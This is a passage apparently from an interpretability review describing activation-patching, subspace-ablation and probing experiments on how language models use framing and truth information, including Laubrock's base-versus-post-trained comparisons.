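Here "clean" is the score in the prompt that supplies the activation, "corrupt" is the score in the prompt that receives it, and "patched" is the receiving prompt's score after the swap. If clean is 4, corrupt is −8 and patched is −2, the swap recovers half the difference between clean and corrupt. At layer 20 of the tuned model, moving activations from the condemning version into the sympathetic prompt recovered 89% of the difference, and the reverse swap recovered 52%. Konrad and colleagues suggest that the first swap works better because the model already tends to condemn the actions.

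They also removed a four-dimensional subspace in which the framings differ, after making it perpendicular to the "Yes" minus "No" direction. This shrank the effect of framing by 82% at layer 20, compared with at most 23% for any of 20 random subspaces. A single average direction may have much less effect. In *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier analysis of 40 dilemmas in Gemma 3 4B, steering along the mean framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap.

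The evidence that the base model doesn't use the framing is weaker, because it rests mainly on the yes/no scores. The model's answers differ so little that a swap has almost no difference to recover. The base model may also not have treated the prompt as a yes/no question. When Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked base models whether statements were true, two Gemma 3 base models, including the 4B version, gave the two answer words only 18% and 25% of the total probability.

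### Using the truth of a statement

Laubrock's experiments are a better test of whether models use the truth information that probes can decode. They compare six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the end of the judgement prompt separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

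Laubrock swapped activations between the base and post-trained versions of a model to find where the improvement came from, either only at the statement's tokens or only at the tokens after it. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. A probe at the end of the statement could therefore miss a change in how the model uses truth to answer. These results are consistent with the comparison of passive reading and judgement prompts, where the words after the statement accounted for much of the change in direction.

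Post-training can also make models worse at using information. When the models judged whether a German text came from a human or an AI, probes separated the two well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity s by 0.34 on average, where AUROC = Φ(s / √2).

In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 7B. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed on chat messages. A probe trained on news texts in the base model had ranked the chat messages in the same wrong order, so the training seems to have taught the model to use a feature whose relation to the correct answer is reversed in chats.

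Two directions can also differ geometrically and still have similar causal effects. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found perpendicular directions for the style of moral reasoning and for the verdict in three instruction-tuned models, and intervening on the style direction changed the models' behaviour. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* tested directions for six moral systems in 13 models. The directions were distinguishable, but one could substitute for another in causal tests, though not equally well both ways.
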